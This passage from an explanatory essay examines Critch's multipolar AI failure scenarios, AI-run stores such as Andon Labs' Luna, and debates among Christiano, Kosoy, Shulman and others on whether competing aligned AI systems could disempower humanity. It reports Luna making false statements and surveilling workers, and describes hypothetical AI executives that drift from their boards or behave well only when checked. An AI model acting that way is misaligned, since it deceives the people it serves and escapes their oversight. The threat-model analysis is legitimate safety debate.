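The shopkeeping agents were still easy to fool. A staff member convinced one of them, without evidence, that colleagues had voted for a particular name for the chief executive, and the agent then announced that an employee had been elected to the job. The agents also nearly agreed to a contract for onions at a fixed future price, which American law has banned since 1958. They had no access to a payment system for purchases, so a person had to check each one. The agents fell far short of modelling human institutions "extremely reliably", as the DAOs do by Day 90, although the models were a year old by the end of 2026.

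Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in those shops, has since given agents more freedom. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that it opened a store there in April 2026 under an agent called Luna, which had $100,000, a three-year lease and instructions to make a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, but mishandled their schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that Luna handled prices and suppliers while human attendants greeted customers and restocked the shelves. According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), Luna made false statements about the store, surveilled employees and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. Fortune (2026) reported that Andon Labs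 also has an AI-run café, where a lead agent directs others that handle purchasing, logistics and customers.

Simulations have found similar weaknesses. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), AI agents searched for products, negotiated and paid on behalf of simulated users. The users lost out because their agents made mistakes, not because the agents had different interests. Studies reviewed in *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) found overspending, unreasonable purchases and biases that varied from model to model. Agents like these would be poorly suited to taking over the world economy, but developers have the strongest commercial reasons to fix such errors.

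The financial infrastructure is further along. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets agents pay for things online, and ERC-8004, a proposed standard for checking an agent's identity and reputation. No protocol yet determines who gets a resource when many agents want the same one. The DAOs in Critch's story face this problem when they divide up the Earth.

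### Fast markets and the steps still missing

Hammond and colleagues expect more instability like that of the 2010 flash crash as fast-moving agents spread. Even simple programs can get into a loop. In 2011 two pricing bots on Amazon kept raising their prices in response to each other until both listed a biology textbook for $24 million. If many agents run on the same few models, they may also fail in the same way at the same time. DAOs built from a single CoinMart release would share that risk, but defenders might also be able to exploit the same flaw in all of them.

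Besides enforced pauses, Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators could make systems return to earlier strategies when their behaviour crosses a threshold, or limit how many agents interact. A threshold based on sharp price swings would probably not be triggered in the flash economy, where goods get steadily cheaper and nobody complains. Regulators would instead have to watch how much trade DAOs broker and how many mines, factories and media outlets they control.

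By the end of 2026, some early steps of the story existed on a small scale, while the later ones did not.

| Step in Critch's story | State at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agents bargain in ordinary language and close deals | Exists in small markets |
| Agents pay one another in digital currency | Protocols exist |
| Agents run businesses and hire people | Exists in a few shops and a café, with human support |
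| Agents do AI research to improve their own bargaining | Agents do AI research, but for human organisations |
| Agents predict institutions reliably and steer companies with selective leaks | Not demonstrated at anything like this scale |
| Agents have deals with almost every major company | Does not exist |
| Agents control mines and factories that need no people | Does not exist |
| Factories build complete copies of themselves | Does not exist |

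Luna also differs from Critch's DAOs in having a company behind it. Its two full-time employees formally work for Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay and legal protections, so they know whom to hold responsible. Even for agents that act for a known person, Anthropic noted in April 2026 that the necessary legal and policy frameworks did not yet exist.

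## Do the stories need misaligned AI?

The flash war barely needs misaligned AI, because a false alarm is enough to start it. The answer is less clear for the Production Web and the flash economy, because in those stories software that people built to make money for them ends up killing them. Much of the discussion under *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* was about whether this could happen if every AI system were intent-aligned with its own user or owner.

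### Owners who lose everything

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, thought the stories described ordinary misalignment. In her reading, the management assistants and DAOs fail the people who own or use them, which is what researchers already fear from a single AI system. She accepted that several systems could each serve a different person and still leave everyone worse off, as fishing crews do when they overfish shared waters. But she didn't think Critch's stories showed this.

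After reading Critch's replies to others, Kosoy restated his argument in a form she thought had merit. In this version, keeping an AI system aligned makes it somewhat less capable, so competition pushes companies to give up alignment unless their systems can make deals to keep it. Researchers should therefore learn how to build cooperative AI. Kosoy objected that people with aligned AI could ask it to do this research, and that even an uncooperative system would have a reason to make itself cooperative if it saw a small chance that its rivals would do the same.

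This depends on the AI becoming good at designing agreements before competition has done its damage. Companies may build systems that excel at profitable work long before they build any that excel at designing agreements.

Paul Christiano, who had led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, asked what an aligned firm would do wrong. He argued that it would also automate, trade and produce as much as it could, but its shareholders would still decide how to use the proceeds. If food and oxygen ran short, its AI would work as hard to secure them as to build factories. An aligned chief executive would warn the board, because the company's owners would die with everyone else.

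One commenter pointed out that real firms try to raise the value of their shares, which may not benefit their shareholders. A company can raise that value by poisoning the town where a shareholder lives, or by ruining another company the shareholder has invested in. An AI system that learned this goal could harm its owners too, but these harms are far less extreme than a firm letting all its owners suffocate.

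Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. He imagined an automated chief executive that at first has regular "alignment check-ins" with its board. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the executive to act without them, even after it warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well. Every board would prefer that all boards kept the meetings, but they cannot agree to do so. Critch called this a bargaining failure, and conceded that he should have used the term in the stories. He also warned against treating nearly perfect alignment as perfect, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero.

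Christiano was willing to treat alignment as a matter of degree, but thought this chief executive had very little of it. He considered a system that keeps its board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants to be a central example of misalignment, along with one that behaves well only when somebody can check. Critch's multiplication doesn't settle the question, because errors compound that way only if nothing corrects them, and a well-aligned system would try to correct its own.

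Another commenter suggested that the disagreement might depend on how much work the check-ins take. If a small team can correct the system in a couple of days, it was only slightly misaligned, but if correcting it takes a large part of the effort that went into training it, Christiano's description is better.

The flash economy is even harder to defend as a story about aligned AI. The developers who build the DAOs soon drop out of the plot, and nobody holds check-ins with them. Three of the DAOs agree to divide up the planet without a fight, but their deal leaves out people, including the developers. Clarke and Martin also classed these systems as misaligned.

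### The price of caring about people

Competition can drive out human values only if firms that look after people lose to firms that don't. Christiano thought the caring firms would lose ground too slowly for it to matter. Suppose the average owner reinvests 99% of their income, while you reinvest 95% and spend the rest on human welfare. He estimated that your share of the world's wealth would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold.

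The simplest model gives an even smaller loss. Let wealth grow at a rate proportional to the fraction of income reinvested. If you reinvest s and the average is a, then after the economy has grown by a factor G you keep this fraction of your original share:

G^((s − a)/a)

With s = 0.95, a = 0.99 and G = 10,000, you keep 69% and end up nearly 7,000 times richer than when you started.

A larger gap in savings rates would be much more serious. Christiano put the world's current savings rate at about 25%. If you kept saving 25% while the average rose to 99%, your share would fall to a thousandth of what it was, though you would still be ten times richer. Whether you could live on that would depend on how much the machines would pay for farmland. The model also assumes that property is secure, whereas the DAOs in the flash economy fortify their land and don't need to buy out its former owners.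 Christiano thought war would redistribute wealth far faster than differences in saving would.

Critch agreed that keeping humans alive would take very few resources in the long run, but he was more worried about the early years. He described two rival cultures that both want to preserve human values. A subculture in one of them starts to put efficient business and power first, and the change is too subtle to make leaders on either side negotiate a limit. The first culture becomes more productive and begins to threaten the second, which responds by letting a similar subculture grow. Each subculture's AI does what its members want, and people who care little about human survival eventually control both sides.

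Christiano asked why people who sought power for its own sake would get ahead of people who cared about human flourishing but also invested. Critch answered that those who cared about flourishing would often find it easiest to gain influence by investing in the power-seekers or copying them. He also drew on a suggestion by Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk, that groups with unified values can coordinate better than groups with mixed ones. The parts of each culture devoted to production might then cooperate better with each other than the two cultures could as wholes.

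Copying explains how the power-seekers would spread once they were ahead, but Christiano still wanted to know how they would get ahead. He also asked for an example of the cooperation. He argued that an American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese competitors would do worse than one that sold them, so competition should eliminate such generosity. Critch replied that two monopolies might still agree to charge each other less if both gained.

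Critch's more general claim was that machines would bargain more easily over simple goals, such as output, than over complicated ones, such as human values. This is plausible for much of what people care about. But the people in the Production Web die for lack of farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and a contract could specify minimum amounts of these about as easily as tonnes of steel.

### Would governments stop it?

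Shulman's argument relied on governments. In 2021 the United States, its NATO allies and Japan had a combined GDP of more than $40 trillion and China had more than $14 trillion, and the AI and computing industries were even more concentrated. These powers regulate companies, and sometimes invade small countries, for reasons much less serious than extinction. If their AI advisers were aligned well enough not to lie about an approaching catastrophe, leaders would learn that they themselves were about to die. They would be few enough to make a deal, and they could slow down while staying ahead of everyone else. Shulman thought that reasonably good alignment between each AI system and its user would remove "a supermajority of the risk".

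He made an exception for a world in which tiny firms or countries could match the superpowers before the superpowers could stop them. The flash economy is close to this exception, because anyone can build a DAO with free software. Honest advisers would help only if governments had them early and the advisers were capable enough to see what the DAOs were doing.

Shulman expected leaders to behave as they had in avoiding nuclear war, and contrasted this with their slower response to climate change. Another writer, later discussing a similar risk, made the opposite point by noting that governments still do too little about climate change even though scientists have described its consequences in detail. The flash economy is more like nuclear war than climate change in that the danger is close and would kill the leaders too. But leaders have had decades to learn how to avoid a nuclear war, and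 they would have about a year in the flash economy.

Critch put the chance at 10% or more this century of a race to the bottom, in which two or more cultures gradually give up control over their technology until humanity unintentionally goes extinct. He put the chance of a unipolar takeover at most at about 3%. Both were well below his estimates from about three years earlier, because AI researchers had become more willing to discuss the dangers and governments were pushing to regulate the industry.

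### Twenty nearly aligned systems

One commenter asked Critch whether he had in mind two AI systems that put 90% of their weight on human values and 10% on controlling resources, but still ended up in a ruthless race that made the Earth uninhabitable. An example with more systems and invented numbers shows how this could happen.

Suppose there are 20 systems, and each scores an outcome as

U = 0.9H + 0.1R.

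Each system's score is 0.9H + 0.1R, where H measures how well the world serves human values, from 0 to 1, and R is the amount of resources the system owns. At the start, H is 1 and R is 0. A system that races for resources raises its R by 0.5 but lowers H by 0.05 for everyone. Racing therefore raises its score by 0.1 × 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.005 whatever the others do, so all 20 systems race. H falls to 0, and every system's score drops from 0.9 to 0.05. If there were only two systems, H would fall to 0.9 and their scores to 0.86.

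This supports Critch's claim that systems which mostly care about human values can together destroy them. No single system does most of the damage. But the game also supports Christiano, because slightly better alignment would prevent the disaster. If the systems gave human values a weight of 0.91 instead of 0.9, they would no longer gain by racing. The more systems there are, the better aligned they have to be. With 200 systems that each did a tenth as much damage, the weight would have to be just over 0.99.

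An enforceable agreement would prevent racing without changing the weights. All 20 systems would rather score 0.9 than 0.05, so they would all want a ban on racing. A promise alone would fail, because each could still gain 0.005 by breaking it. A fine of slightly more than 0.05 in resources, about a tenth of what a racer gains, would deter them. Systems that understood the game would have good reason to propose the fine themselves, as Kosoy's argument suggests, but someone would still have to detect the racers and collect the fine.

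In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, American and Chinese AI systems address the enforcement problem by jointly designing a new system, Consensus-1, whose overriding purpose is to enforce a treaty between the two sides. Both countries would have to be sure that Consensus-1 really had this purpose, so alignment is necessary for the agreement too.

The number of parties also matters in the LessWrong post *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, which concludes that humanity could probably survive with a handful of superintelligent systems controlled by a few governments. Having few parties also helps in the game, but only because each racer does limited damage, whereas in the flash war two countries are enough to kill everyone.

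### Which failure to work on

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, discussed Critch's post in his *Alignment Newsletter* alongside a similar story by Christiano. Critch had presented his story mainly as a coordination failure, and Christiano had presented his as an alignment failure. Shah thought both failures made the stories much more plausible, and that neither story would be very plausible if either failure were removed or greatly reduced. Critch agreed. Shah's view fits the 20-system game, where either a little more alignment or a small fine prevents the disaster.

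They still disagreed about what new researchers should do. Critch expected technology companies to work hard on making AI do what they wanted, so he thought an extra researcher could do more good by studying bargaining and cooperation. He also expected companies to release a system once it was reliable enough to give its owners an advantage, even if it wasn't safe enough for a world full of such systems. But he didn't want people already working on alignment to leave the field.

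Christiano answered that few people were working on alignment at the time, and that a field is hard to expand quickly when it suddenly becomes urgent. Companies might also be satisfied with systems that only appeared to work well, so commercial pressure might not make the systems safe. Shah leaned towards alignment for technical research, but thought a person's own interest in a subject mattered more.

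LessWrong users who later reviewed the post disagreed about its main idea. The reviewer who had doubted its economic assumptions still asked everyone they mentored in alignment to study it, because it showed that AI could cause a catastrophe without any one agent taking over the world. Another user agreed that it was well written and that such structural problems were real, but thought the biggest dangers came from agents and called the post a distraction from them.

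### Obedient machines, indifferent owners

By October 2024, Critch put more emphasis on what some people want than he had in his 2023 paper with Russell. *My Theory of Change for Working in AI Healthtech* puts the chance that humanity will not survive the development of AI at about 85%. Of this, 35 percentage points come from losing control of one of the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) systems. The other 50 come from what Critch calls industrial dehumanization, in which people survive that first danger but gradually hand the economy over to machines. He cited the 2021 post as an earlier account of this process. His 2024 figures are far higher than those he gave in 2021, although the categories differ slightly and his earlier 10% was a minimum.

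The AI systems in this account may be entirely obedient. Critch expects between 1% and 10% of people to tolerate AI replacing humanity, an attitude he calls successionism. Some of these people think humanity deserves to disappear, some care only about their own goals, and some may put an AI partner first. Based on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, he estimated that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, were willing to accept human extinction for the sake of other goals.

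This is close to the power-seeking subculture of 2021, with clearer motives. It avoids Kosoy's objection, since the AI does what its owners want, but it doesn't explain why successionists would win. The other 90% or more of humanity would have AI too, and could use it to regulate or outcompete them. Private conversations are also weak evidence of what people would do if extinction were near.

Critch's remedy is to strengthen industries that serve people and are of no use to machines, such as healthcare, farming, education and entertainment. Businesses in these industries would have a commercial reason to support policies that keep people alive. He co-founded a healthcare company partly for this purpose. A commenter on the healthtech post didn't understand how the plan would work in practice. The commenter also doubted that industrial dehumanization would be what killed people, because technology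 powerful enough to run the whole economy could probably kill everyone much faster, through an accident or a deliberate attack.

In the comments, Critch considered what would have killed everyone if humanity were extinct by 2035. He thought the most likely cause was loss of control, including cases where it led to industrial dehumanization. He considered successionism less likely on so short a timescale. Misaligned AI therefore matters more in a fast story like the flash economy than in the slow decline he now fears most.

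### The argument over gradual disempowerment

The same dispute returned in 2025, after Jan Kulveit and colleagues published *Gradual Disempowerment*, which argued that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government step by step as AI replaced them, without any AI system staging a takeover. A critic discussing the paper online cited Kosoy's objection to Critch. One of the paper's authors replied that Kosoy had been answering a slightly different claim. Companies and states, more than individuals, develop and use AI, and a system aligned with an institution may serve it at the expense of the people in it. Even presidents and chief executives often serve their institutions more than they direct them.

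The critic expected powerful people to ask their AI advisers whether a proposed change would make them lose their power, and to reject it if so. The author doubted that the advice would always be much use, because an AI system under government supervision might tell citizens that they were losing power and then refuse to help them reform the government.

Another participant described a contest between two teams, A and B, in which only the more powerful team after a week survives. Team A tells its AI to gain as much power as possible. Team B does the same but insists that its humans stay in charge. The participant predicted that Team A would win and that its humans would lose control.

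The critic replied that if alignment were solved, B's AI could compete just as hard and still let people decide how to use what it won. B would then have almost a 50% chance of winning with its humans in control. Without a solution, B might delay for a month to work on alignment. If B were equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead, it would still be ahead after the delay in a third of cases. With a 50% chance that the work succeeded, B's chance of winning with its humans in control would be one in six. That is a large reduction, but it happens only once, and it comes from the difficulty of alignment. The critic's opponent expected companies to keep facing choices between safety and performance, which would repeatedly give the less careful ones an advantage.

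Even the critic didn't expect the future to be pleasant for everyone, since most people might lose their jobs while a few kept control of the AI. Those few could cheaply support the rest. Another commenter asked whether the race would then resume between countries, and whether countries that supported their people would lose to those that spent everything on power. By Christiano's reasoning about savings, a country that spent a little on its people would fall behind only slowly, but it would lose far more if its rivals used their growing advantage to attack it.
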